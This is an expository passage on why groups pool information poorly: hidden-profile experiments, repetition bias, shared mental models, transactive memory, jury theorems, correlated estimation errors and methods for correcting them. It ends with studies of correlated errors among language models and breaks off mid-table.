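Students choosing an imaginary president may not care much who wins. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes therefore paid people to choose well. They also replaced the descriptions of candidates with plain ratings. Each group member earned a dollar for every positive rating of the winning candidate and lost fifty cents for every negative one.

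Groups of four still chose the best candidate only twice in 18 decisions, which is worse than guessing. When members could take their information sheets into the meeting, groups chose correctly 12 times out of 12. (The same 24 people took part throughout, and the rounds with sheets came last, so practice may have helped a little.)

Without the sheets, members could recall only a third of what they had read. Lightle and colleagues calculated from the sampling formula that members would need to recall about 58% before the pooled facts would tend to favour the best candidate, even if they shared everything they recalled and made no mistakes.

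The researchers then made the task easier by cutting the number of facts about each candidate from 16 to seven. Members now recalled 85% of what they had read. If groups had pooled everything their members recalled without errors, they would have succeeded 78% of the time. They succeeded in 14 of 40 decisions, or 35%.

These groups did not seem to be holding information back. Most filled in a checklist of all the ratings as they talked, and 93% chose a candidate who scored highest on their own checklist. But the checklists contained mistakes, because members misremembered about 13% of the ratings they had seen. When the rating was shared, other members could correct the mistake, and groups did so in 124 of 141 cases. Nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared rating, because nobody else had seen it.

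In a hidden profile, this difference in correction favours the worse candidate. The shared facts support that candidate, so the group's case for it becomes more accurate as members talk, while errors remain in the case for the better one. Lightle and colleagues calculate that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected mistakes about unshared facts as often as mistakes about shared ones. Groups may also spend so long on shared facts partly because members are checking one another's memories.

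Lightle's participants also stated a preference before the meeting, yet this did no harm when they had their sheets. Many of Faulmüller's participants stuck to a wrong first choice even with all the lists available, probably because those lists described the applicants in words. Someone who already likes an applicant can decide that a strict manner in lectures hardly matters, but a rating that costs fifty cents leaves no such room for interpretation. Having the facts on paper may therefore be enough only when everyone agrees on what they are worth.

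### Repetition and approval

Groups tend to repeat shared facts, and people find it hard to ignore repetition. Fiedler and colleagues had people listen alone to recordings about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. The best applicant had six good qualities and two bad ones, but the recording repeated the bad ones, so listeners heard six good statements and four bad. A mediocre applicant had three of each, but listeners heard seven good statements and three bad.

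Without repetitions, people rated the best applicant at 60 out of 100 and the mediocre one at 46. With repetitions, the ratings were 55 and 56. Warning people not to count repeated statements made no clear difference, with ratings of 55 and 60.

In a second experiment, the same speaker repeated each statement, and the bias was about as strong, though people also became better at telling good applicants from bad ones. This suggests that the bias didn't depend on listeners treating repetition by different speakers as confirmation. A different warning worked better. When listeners learned that particular flatmates had selfish reasons for repeating certain points, they corrected most of the bias in their ratings. They still remembered the repeated statements better than the others, so the bias might return when they thought about the applicants later.

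Members may repeat shared facts partly because doing so wins approval. When someone mentions a fact the others already know, the others can confirm it, and the speaker seems well informed. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman proposed in 1999 that this encourages groups to keep returning to shared facts.

Faulmüller and colleagues tested whether such confirmation is what makes people stick to a wrong choice. Their participants read a made-up discussion in which two other members confirmed facts that mostly favoured candidate B. Among participants whose own information had favoured C, 58% stayed with C and 19% switched to B. So people tended to keep their first choice even when the confirmed facts supported someone else. Because the participants only read a discussion, we can't tell from this experiment whether approval affects which facts people mention.

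### Keeping quiet on purpose

The explanations so far assume that members want the group to choose well. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero argued in 2004 that researchers should stop taking this for granted, because people also choose what to say to get what they want. For example, a manager who favours one supplier might not mention a complaint that only she has seen.

Groups can fail even when no one hides information for personal gain. Lightle's participants all earned more if the best candidate won, so they had nothing to gain by hiding a fact, yet they usually chose badly. Hiding information for personal gain could make matters worse in organisations where members have more at stake.

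However, conflicting interests do not always lead people to neglect unshared facts. *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect* (Myers, 2018) reports two experiments. In the first, 117 students met in groups of three to choose between two options. Each student earned money if the group chose the right option, but also if it chose the one that student was paid to favour. Two facts helped predict the right option, and in some groups only one member knew the second. Myers found no evidence in either experiment that a fact had less influence when fewer people knew it.

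He suggests that conflict may encourage members to look beyond what they all know. But the students in the first experiment had only one important unshared fact to pass on, which is much easier than pooling dozens from memory. There were also only 39 groups, and none in which members had purely common interests, so it is hard to tell whether the conflict or the simple task made the difference.

### The results across many studies

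In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the unshared facts available to them, and this mattered more than the proportion of the discussion they spent on those facts.

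*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups, including work teams as well as groups making decisions in laboratories. It distinguished two kinds of information sharing. Mentioning facts that only one member had known correlated with team performance at 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Talking openly and broadly about the work, regardless of who already knew the facts, correlated at 0.32.

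Openness was more closely related to how united the team felt (a correlation of 0.31) than mentioning unshared facts was (0.11). Managers therefore cannot assume that a team whose members talk freely has pooled its knowledge. These correlations do not prove that sharing caused better performance, and many of the studies measured openness by asking members, who may remember a successful team as more open than it was. The correlation between information sharing of either kind and objective measures of performance, such as profits, was only 0.21.

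Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams share more when their members are similar and when more of them could have reached the right decision alone. So the teams with the most to gain from pooling their knowledge seem to do less of it. Cooperative teams shared more, which fits the argument about strategic silence, although cooperation, too, was usually rated by the members themselves.

In their data, groups clearly spent more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones. A 2010 meta-analysis of 20 publications also found this bias, but it was smaller than the researchers had expected. The bias was weaker when groups had few options and when they had less than half an hour to talk. It also tended to be weaker in hidden profiles than in tasks with equally attractive options. If groups neglect unshared facts less in hidden profiles and still usually fail, what they discuss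 probably doesn't fully explain the failure. This agrees with the experiments in which people saw every fact and still kept their first choice.

### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

Members with little time might skip the facts and tell one another how likely they think each option is to be right. Among perfectly rational people, this can reveal much of the evidence, since a listener can often work out from someone's probability what that person must have seen. But they can also agree completely while the evidence stays hidden.

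In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann considered two people who would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge here means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

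In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described how two people could come to agree on the probability of an event. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If there are finitely many possibilities, they eventually agree on one probability. But that probability may differ from the one they would have reached by telling each other what they had seen.

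An example with two coins shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Ana sees heads. Ben's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says one half. She would have said the same if she had seen tails, so her answer tells Ben nothing about her coin. Ben also says one half, and Ana likewise learns nothing about his coin. They could repeat these answers forever. Both are honest and rational, and they agree completely, but if either said "heads" or "tails", the other would immediately know whether the coins match.

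The example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each coin lands heads 60% of the time, Ana says 0.6 when she sees heads and 0.4 when she sees tails. Ben can then work out what she saw and whether the coins match. But this works only if Ben knows how the coins are biased and trusts Ana to calculate correctly, and if Ana doesn't round her answer to "about half". People in meetings rarely know this much about how their colleagues reached a number.

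The three judges in the hidden profile are in much the same position. Each can honestly report a mild preference for B, but nothing in that report suggests to the others that A has six good points.

### How common are hidden profiles?

Experimenters design hidden profiles to mislead every member of a group, but many ordinary decisions are less misleading. Stasser and Titus give an example in which three people choose between options A and B. There are eleven equally convincing arguments, seven for A and four for B. If each person knows three arguments for A and two for B, all of them prefer A, and the group will choose correctly even if nobody mentions what they know. The same is true if each person knows five for A and four for B. The group goes wrong only when most of the arguments for A are unshared but everyone knows all four for B, so that each person knows three for A and four for B.

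Such a division would rarely arise by chance. If each of three people learned five of the eleven arguments at random, each would have about a 20% chance of seeing more arguments for B than for A. All three would be misled less than 1% of the time, and a majority about 10% of the time, so a simple vote would usually give the right answer.

But members do not usually learn facts at random. Everyone on a hiring panel reads the CV, which the candidate wrote. Someone who wants a project approved will send the favourable figures to the whole committee. Organisations also bring specialists together because each knows something the others do not. In these situations, the shared facts can all favour one option, while a single member may know the reason to choose another. The experiments show how groups handle such situations, but cannot show how often they arise.

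The usual procedure may also make groups look worse than they would be at work. Members are often strangers who must rely on memory, whereas managers, as Lightle and colleagues acknowledge, normally have their information with them. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) let people make notes for the discussion and told them to give every attribute of the candidates equal weight. Of the 44 groups they analysed, 23 chose correctly, compared with one group in 15 in Faulmüller's experiment, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

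Members of a real committee have no experimenter to guarantee that unshared facts are true and relevant. A claim that only one person can vouch for may be mistaken or self-serving, so it can be sensible to give it less weight than a fact that three colleagues have checked. But the committee can't decide how much to trust the claim until someone mentions it.

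## When does common understanding of the task and of one another help?

Participants in hidden-profile experiments are often strangers who know only that the others may have facts they lack. Members of a working team usually also know how the work is done, who is responsible for what, and which colleague to ask about a given problem. Teams with more of this common understanding tend to perform moderately better, probably because members can anticipate one another's actions and take their questions to the right person. But common understanding can't correct a mistake that every member makes, and much of the evidence for its benefits is correlational.

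### Anticipating what a teammate will do

In 1990, the psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas noticed that expert teams could often coordinate without talking. They attributed this to shared mental models, the members' similar understanding of their work.

Suppose a pilot breaks off an attack and turns hard to make a second run. A weapons officer who expects this will start preparing during the turn. If he thinks they are going home, he will prepare for the wrong thing or have to ask. Each person predicts what the other will do from their own understanding of the mission, so the more similar their understanding is, the more often they predict correctly. They could also talk, but they may not have time.

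People can't easily write down their mental model of a task, so researchers infer it. They list concepts from the task, such as altitude and airspeed, and ask each member to rate how closely every pair is related. A program called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network that links the concepts a person sees as most closely related. Researchers score similarity by comparing members' networks with one another, and accuracy by comparing them with an expert's.

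Team members can understand a task in much the same way but understand it badly, so a team can score well on similarity and badly on accuracy. Suppose two members' networks have six links each and share five. The two networks contain seven different links, so a simple index of their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. If an expert's network also has six links but shares only two with each member's, each member's accuracy by the same index is 2/10, or 0.20.

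In *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) used this kind of measure with 56 pairs of students who flew missions together in a flight-combat simulation. Pairs with more similar models of the task or of the team later worked together better and performed better. Once the researchers accounted for how well the partners worked together, similarity no longer predicted performance. This fits the idea that similar models help by making coordination easier.

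However, Mathieu and colleagues measured the students' models and did not assign them, so something else, such as cognitive ability, may have produced both the similar models and the good scores. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010) reports that among 67 three-person teams in a simulated search-and-capture task, those with higher average cognitive ability also had more similar and more accurate models.

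### Knowing whom to ask

In a transactive memory system, by contrast, members benefit from knowing different things. On a design team, someone who hears about a faulty circuit board can tell the hardware specialist and then forget the details. Anyone who later needs those details asks the specialist. This works only if members agree on who the specialist is.

Common understanding helps when it lets people avoid learning the same things. Suppose there are 60 facts to learn and each of two people can remember 20. If each picks 20 at random, they will have about seven in common and know about 33 between them. If they divide the facts, they will know 40.

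Psychologist Daniel Wegner first described transactive memory in couples. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) studied 118 people who had been dating their partner for at least three months. Some did a memory task with their partner and others with someone from another couple. The two people in each pair studied the material together without communicating, then recalled it separately. The couples remembered more than the improvised pairs. Since they couldn't talk, they may have relied on what they already knew about each other, for example by leaving the history items to the partner who liked history.

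The result reversed when the experimenters told each person which categories to remember. Couples then did worse than improvised pairs, perhaps because the assigned division conflicted with the one they were used to.

The best-known experiment on transactive memory in work groups is in Liang, Moreland and Argote's *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995). They taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and build a radio. People who had trained in a group stayed with it, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

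The researchers looked for three signs of transactive memory in videotapes of the groups: specialisation (members remembered different parts of the procedure), credibility (they trusted one another's knowledge of radios) and coordination (they worked together smoothly). The analysis indicated that training together helped mainly because the groups had developed a transactive memory system.

Members who had trained together also knew one another better, which might have helped for other reasons. In a later experiment, the same researchers gave a team-building exercise to groups whose members had trained separately. These groups still did less well than groups that had trained together, so getting acquainted was apparently not enough. The radio experiment compared one kind of group with another, so we can't tell from it whether a group built a better radio than its best member would have built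 alone.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually measure transactive memory with a questionnaire in which members rate their team's specialisation, credibility and coordination. Lewis and Herndon (2011) warn against treating these three signs as the system itself, since a team might coordinate smoothly just because its work is easy. They also suggest that transactive memory helps most when a task needs several kinds of specialised knowledge and members can tell who has which. It should help much less with tasks such as a letters-to-numbers puzzle, which requires no specialised knowledge.

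### How closely understanding and performance go together

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams. It used "team cognition" to cover both shared mental models and transactive memory, and found a correlation of 0.38 with team performance. Team cognition could therefore account for about 14% of the variance in performance (0.38 squared).

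Team cognition partly overlaps with other qualities of good teams. How united members felt and how well they worked together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance, and adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4%.

*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with nearly twice as many studies. The overall result hardly changed, but the order of the two forms reversed.

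| Correlation with team performance | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Both forms together | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Transactive memory systems | 0.44 | 0.29 |

If the update kept all the earlier results, the added studies must have averaged only about 0.2 for transactive memory and about 0.45 for shared mental models. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's more specialised and scattered teams depend more on a common view of their task, but the added studies may also have used different tasks or measures. Because the ranking reversed when researchers added more studies, it is a poor guide to which of the two a particular team needs.

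In DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's 2010 analysis, transactive memory correlated less strongly with performance in decision-making teams (0.30) than in action teams, such as military crews (0.47), or project teams (0.54). They had expected it to matter most in decision-making teams, since these have to combine knowledge. The figure for decision-making teams is uncertain because it rests on only six results. It may also be lower because knowing who has a fact helps less when nobody realises the fact is needed. A committee that has never heard of a complaint has no reason to ask about it, whereas a crew member notices when a tool they need is missing.

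Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, asked in which teams common understanding was most closely related to performance. They expected it to be those with little else to rely on, such as teams without a clear leader. Their analysis of 107 studies again found an overall correlation of 0.35, with these differences:

| Stronger correlation | Weaker correlation |
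|---|---|
| Members differ in gender, age or similar respects (0.42) | Members are alike in these respects (0.32) |
| Team depends heavily on outsiders (0.41) | Team works fairly independently (0.32) |
| No clear leader (0.35) | Clear leader (0.28) |
| Members work mostly at the same time (0.36) | Members work mostly at different times (0.22) |
| Members work in the same place (0.35) | Members work in different places (0.27) |

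The first three differences fit the prediction, but the differences for time and place contradict it. Niler and colleagues had expected scattered teams to need common understanding more, because their members have fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding. They suggest that scattered teams may rely on chat logs and shared documents instead. Or teams that work side by side may do more urgent work, which leaves less time to ask questions.

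These explanations are tentative. Only six results came from teams working at different times, and only three from teams working in different places. When the researchers also accounted for how each study had defined and measured common understanding, having a clear leader no longer made a difference. There were too few studies to tell whether the mix of members made a difference.

The three reviews report similar overall figures partly because they share evidence, like the doctors who relied on one laboratory report. Both later reviews started from the studies in the 2010 one, so their agreement gives less support than agreement among independent reviews would.

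### Does understanding cause success?

A correlation of 0.35 could arise because common understanding improves performance, but success could also improve understanding. Members of a successful team have good reason to trust one another's knowledge, and they may stay together long enough to learn who knows what. Niler and colleagues say which causes which is still an open question.

Ratings can also inflate the correlation. In 2010, it was 0.44 when people judged the team's performance and 0.31 when researchers used objective measures, such as a score in a simulation. A supervisor may give a team credit for seeming well organised, and members who feel they understand one another may rate their work highly. But objective results such as sales depend partly on luck and the economy, which would weaken the correlation even if understanding mattered.

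DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found almost the same correlation in the 20 results they could classify as coming from experiments (0.35) as in the 37 from other studies (0.36). But even in an experiment, a correlation between members' measured understanding and their score doesn't show that the understanding affected the score unless the experimenter changed that understanding. The radio experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers decided who trained together. It showed that training together improved the groups' work, though the claim that transactive memory was the reason still rests on what the researchers saw in the videotapes.

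### Strangers and familiar members

Whether knowing one another helps a group can depend on how the facts are divided among its members. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996), in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. Some groups had three people who knew one another, some had two who knew each other and a stranger, and others had three strangers. In some groups every member had all the clues, while in others each member had several clues that nobody else had.

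Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which two or three members knew each other did best when not everyone had every clue.

Gruenfeld and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the groups worked. They describe the strangers as aggregating and the familiar members as pooling information. If aggregating means combining conclusions, as in a vote, that would explain why it worked when every member had all the clues. Each conclusion drew on all the evidence, and combining three of them could cancel out individual errors. When only one member had a decisive clue, the other two could not take it into account unless that member mentioned it.

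This experiment is weaker evidence for transactive memory than it may seem, because the experimenters handed out the clues and friends could not have known from past experience who held which one. Friends may instead have found it easier to speak up, or to contradict the others with a clue that only they had seen. Still, given the reversal, we can't say whether familiar groups make better or worse decisions without knowing how their information is divided.

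### What common understanding can cost

In the 2010 analysis, performance correlated at 0.30 with the similarity between members' models and at 0.34 with the models' accuracy, a difference too small to mean much. One reason similarity matters about as much as accuracy may be that much of what a team has to agree on is convention. If two people carrying a stretcher both expect to turn left, they will turn smoothly even if going right would have been quicker.

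Agreement does not make a factual belief true. If both stretcher-bearers wrongly believe that the patient has no allergies, their agreement will not make penicillin any safer. It also makes the mistake harder to catch, since a colleague who believed something else might have objected. Being able to work without talking then becomes dangerous, because neither of them has a reason to mention the assumption.

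A team that divides its knowledge also depends on each specialist being available. Suppose a job requires three kinds of knowledge, each held by a different person, and each person is available 90% of the time. If their absences are unrelated, all three will be available only 73% of the time. If each could do the whole job, at least one would be available 99.9% of the time. In the terms used earlier, specialisation turns a disjunctive task into a conjunctive one. When a specialist is absent, the others may also know too little about that person's subject to notice their own mistakes.

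Even when the specialist is present, colleagues may trust the wrong person or trust the right one too much. The study *Slippage in the System* warns that the benefits of transactive memory depend on members correctly identifying one another's expertise. The questionnaires don't test this, because a credibility score measures how much members trust one another, not whether they should. Colleagues may also mistake confidence for expertise, as some of Zarnoth and Sniezek's pairs did.

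Real experts also make mistakes, and the rest of the group may not know enough to catch them, as with the unshared ratings in Lightle's experiment. Teams can reduce this risk by having a second person learn the most important facts, although this brings back some of the overlap in knowledge that transactive memory avoids.

### Sharing who knows what

Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) tested whether people need to train together to get the benefits of transactive memory. Before some groups began work, they told the members how skilled each of them was at different parts of the task. This information improved the groups' transactive memory and performance, even though the members had not communicated beforehand and did not have to learn one another's skills.

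Learning who knows what also takes far less effort than learning what everyone knows. In a team of five specialists who each know 100 different facts, each member would have to learn 400 more facts to know everything, but only the other four members' subjects to know whom to ask.

Knowing who knows what also leaves members free to judge the evidence separately. On the hiring panel, for example, one member has telephoned a candidate's former employer. If she tells the others only that she made the call, they know whom to ask about the candidate's last job and can still form their own opinions of the CV. If she begins by repeating what the employer said, and the employer had confused the candidate with someone else, that mistake may affect all three members' opinions.

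The panel needs to hear what the employer said before it decides, and members can ask more easily if they know about the call. Stasser and Titus's students, by contrast, could not have known which member to ask about which candidate.

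## How can information that helps every member make the group less accurate?

If every member of a hiring panel hears what a candidate's former employer said, each member's judgment can improve while their combined judgment gets worse, because errors from a shared source don't cancel out. The panel is counting one piece of evidence many times, and it can often correct for this if it knows which information its members share.

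### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered people voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. The majority's probability of being right then increases with the number of voters and approaches 1. (The theorem uses odd numbers of voters to avoid ties.) If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

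The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even voters in a secret ballot may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room, so their errors may not be independent. Dietrich and List point out that jurors who all judge the same body of evidence therefore violate Condorcet's assumption of independence.

Suppose the evidence at a trial points to the truth 90% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly two thirds of the time. A single juror is right about 63% of the time. A very large jury will almost certainly reach the verdict the evidence supports, so it will be right 90% of the time. Adding more jurors can't raise that figure, because they would all be reading the same evidence.

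If the theorem is applied separately to each possible body of evidence, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But the theorem would then require jurors to be right more often than not even when the evidence is misleading, which is when they are usually wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It concludes that larger groups can plausibly be more reliable, but not that very large ones are infallible.

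### How soon extra members stop helping

For numerical estimates, a short formula shows how much correlated errors cost. Suppose that *n* people make estimates that are right on average, that each person's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first does not. With σ² set to 1, the formula gives these values:

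| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.440 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.370 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.505 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 and each person's error variance is 1, going from one person to five cuts the variance of the group's average by 0.56, while adding another 95 people cuts it by only another 0.13.

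The same formula tells us how many independent people a group is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of ten people's estimates, when their errors have a correlation of 0.3, is about as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent estimates. Adding more people with the same correlation can't raise that equivalent number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Members of a group can disagree widely and still make correlated errors. If five people guess heights from 80 to 120 metres for a tower that is 200 metres tall, their guesses vary a lot but are all far too low. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of groups of language models, therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than a wide spread of estimates.

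### Ten people and one common signal

Suppose ten people are estimating next year's sales of a product. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that equals the true figure plus an independent random error with variance 1. If they each report their own signal, the average of the ten reports has an error variance of 1/10.

Now all ten also read the same market report. It too equals the true figure plus a random error with variance 1, unrelated to the others. Each person has two equally good signals and sensibly takes the midpoint:

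estimate = (private signal + common signal) / 2

When each person averages their private signal with the common one, their error variance halves, from 1 to (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. But averaging the ten estimates cancels only the private errors. The group's average is now half the mean of the private signals, which has variance 0.1, plus half the common signal, which still has variance 1. Its error variance is therefore (0.1 + 1)/4, or 0.275, nearly three times the 0.1 it was before.

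The correlation formula gives the same result. The common signal contributes half of each person's error variance, so the correlation between two people's errors is 0.5. The formula then gives 0.5 × [0.5 + 0.5/10] = 0.275.

The group has 11 equally good signals, so the best estimate gives each a weight of 1/11. Its error variance would be 1/11, or 0.091, slightly better than without the report. Averaging the ten members' estimates instead gives the report a weight of 1/2 and each private signal a weight of 1/20, so the report counts ten times as much as any private signal. The common knowledge effect described earlier follows from the same arithmetic.

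If a shared report is as precise as each person's private signal, it makes the average of two people's estimates more accurate, doesn't change the accuracy for three, and makes the average less accurate for four or more. In general, a shared report improves the average of *n* people's estimates only if it is more than *n* − 2 times as precise as each private signal, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. For ten people, the report would have to be more than eight times as precise.

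No member can see the group's loss of accuracy from their own results, because reading the report makes each of them more accurate. Choosing better people doesn't help either. Rilling (2024) notes in *Neutral Pivoting* that shared information can bias the average of even a large and skilled crowd.

### Counting common evidence once

Someone who knows the common evidence and how reliable it is can subtract the extra copies. In the sales example, doubling each estimate and adding the results gives the ten private signals plus ten copies of the report. Subtracting nine copies and dividing by 11 gives the best estimate.

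The same idea applies to probabilities, as a small hidden profile shows. Suppose three doctors read the same laboratory report, which puts the odds of an infection at 4 to 1. Each then examines the patient separately, and each examination halves that doctor's odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, so all three would vote for infection. But if the examinations err independently, the odds should be halved three times, from 4 to 1 to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

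Someone who knows only the doctors' final odds and the odds from the report can still find the right answer. Multiplying the doctors' odds gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which counts the report three times. Dividing twice by the report's odds removes the two extra counts and gives 8/(4 × 4), or 1 to 2. In 1982, Robert Bordley published a multiplicative formula for combining probabilities. In 2010, Franz Dietrich worked out how a group should combine beliefs when its members' information overlaps in more complicated ways.

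Often nobody knows exactly which information the members share. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll therefore ask each person for their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's. The guesses reveal the shared information because people know that others have seen it too.

In the sales example, suppose the market report's figure is 10 and the private signals average 6. The ten estimates then average 8. Members cannot see one another's private signals, so each member expects the others' signals to be close to his or her own estimate, and expects the others to move halfway from there towards the report's figure. Their guesses about one another's estimates therefore average 9. The gap between 8 and 9 shows that the common evidence is raising the estimates. Minimal pivoting, the simplest version of the method, lowers the average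 by the same amount, to 7. Using every signal correctly would give about 6.4.

| Method for the ten people | Error variance | What the person combining the estimates needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the report | 0.100 | The estimates |
| Average with the report | 0.275 | The estimates |
| Minimal pivoting | 0.119 | The estimates and members' guesses about one another |
| Counting the report once | 0.091 | The estimates, the report and its reliability |

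These figures assume that people reason perfectly about what others know, which real people do not. Even so, in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley found that minimal pivoting could do significantly better than the plain average in three experiments, two of which used real-world forecasts. Palley and Soll found that when people estimated a coin's bias, the method helped most if the coin was nearly fair and less if it nearly always landed the same way. Since minimal pivoting usually corrects too little, as in the example, Rilling proposes a stronger adjustment.

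Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy applied a similar idea to votes in 2017. Their method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Many people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. If people predict that 25% will say no and 35% do, the method chooses no. However, the method works only if some voters have reached the right answer. The three doctors all vote for infection, so no other answer can be more popular than predicted.

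### When people also want to match one another

The ten people in the sales example cared only about being right. Investors and companies often also want to do what others are doing, and the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that this desire gives public information extra influence.

In their model, each person sees a public signal with precision α and a private signal with precision β, then chooses an action. The person wants the action to be close to the truth, with weight 1 − *r*, and close to other people's actions, with weight *r*. The best choice gives the public signal a weight of

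α / (α + (1 − *r*)β)

and gives the rest to the private signal. If the signals are equally precise and nobody cares about matching, each gets half the weight. If *r* is 3/4, the public signal gets 80%, because it helps people predict one another as well as the truth.

In this model, people compete to match each other's actions, and one person's gain from matching is another's loss. Society therefore benefits only when people's actions are closer to the truth, and a public signal can push them further away if people give it too much weight. Many people took Morris and Shin's result as a warning that central banks should be careful about how much they reveal.

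Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model actually favours openness. More precise public information does harm only if

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The right-hand side is never more than 1/8, so the harmful case requires people to care more about matching one another than about the truth, and the public signal to have more than eight times the variance of each private one. Svensson considers this extremely unlikely because central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any private person does.

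His formula for social welfare shows that a public signal does harm only within a narrow range of precision. When *r* is 3/4 and the private signal has a precision of 1, people's average squared distance from the truth is 1 with no public signal. It rises to 1.33 when the public signal has a precision of 1/8, returns to 1 at a precision of 1/2, and falls to 0.68 at a precision of 1, equal to that of the private signal.

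In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted that Svensson had opened a debate about the size of the effect. Other economists have changed the model and reached different conclusions. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against openness is considerably stronger when a central bank can also act on its information directly.

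Svensson's argument does not rule out harm to the average in the sales example, where the market report was as accurate as each private signal but still did harm. Svensson, like Morris and Shin, measures how far each person's own action is from the truth. By that measure the report helped, since it halved every member's error variance. It did harm only because the group needed a single answer and used the average. A public forecast can therefore help ten companies that each plan their own production but hurt a committee of ten that averages its members' forecasts.

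### Different AI models, similar mistakes

People often combine language models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. But the major models have all learned from large parts of the public internet, and companies train them in similar ways.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On a second set of questions, usually with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

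Random choice is a low standard, because independent test-takers would also favor the more tempting wrong options. Some apparent errors may also be correct answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got "wrong" and found that models sometimes agreed on an answer because the test was flawed.

A majority vote can fail when many members choose the same wrong answer, whatever draws them to it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors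 were independent, the jury theorem predicts that their majority would be right about 91% of the time. The errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and the majority was right 82.9% of the time.

Errors seem to be even more strongly correlated in forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. But part of the correlation comes from chance in the events. If everyone reasonably gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, every forecaster's probability is 0.7 too low, even if none of them made a mistake. The 0.77 correlation therefore overstates how much the models share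 mistaken reasoning.

Correlations between pairs of models also cannot tell us how a whole group will do. Suppose that three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong:

| | Questions each model gets wrong | Majority is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 1 and 4 | 3 of 4 |
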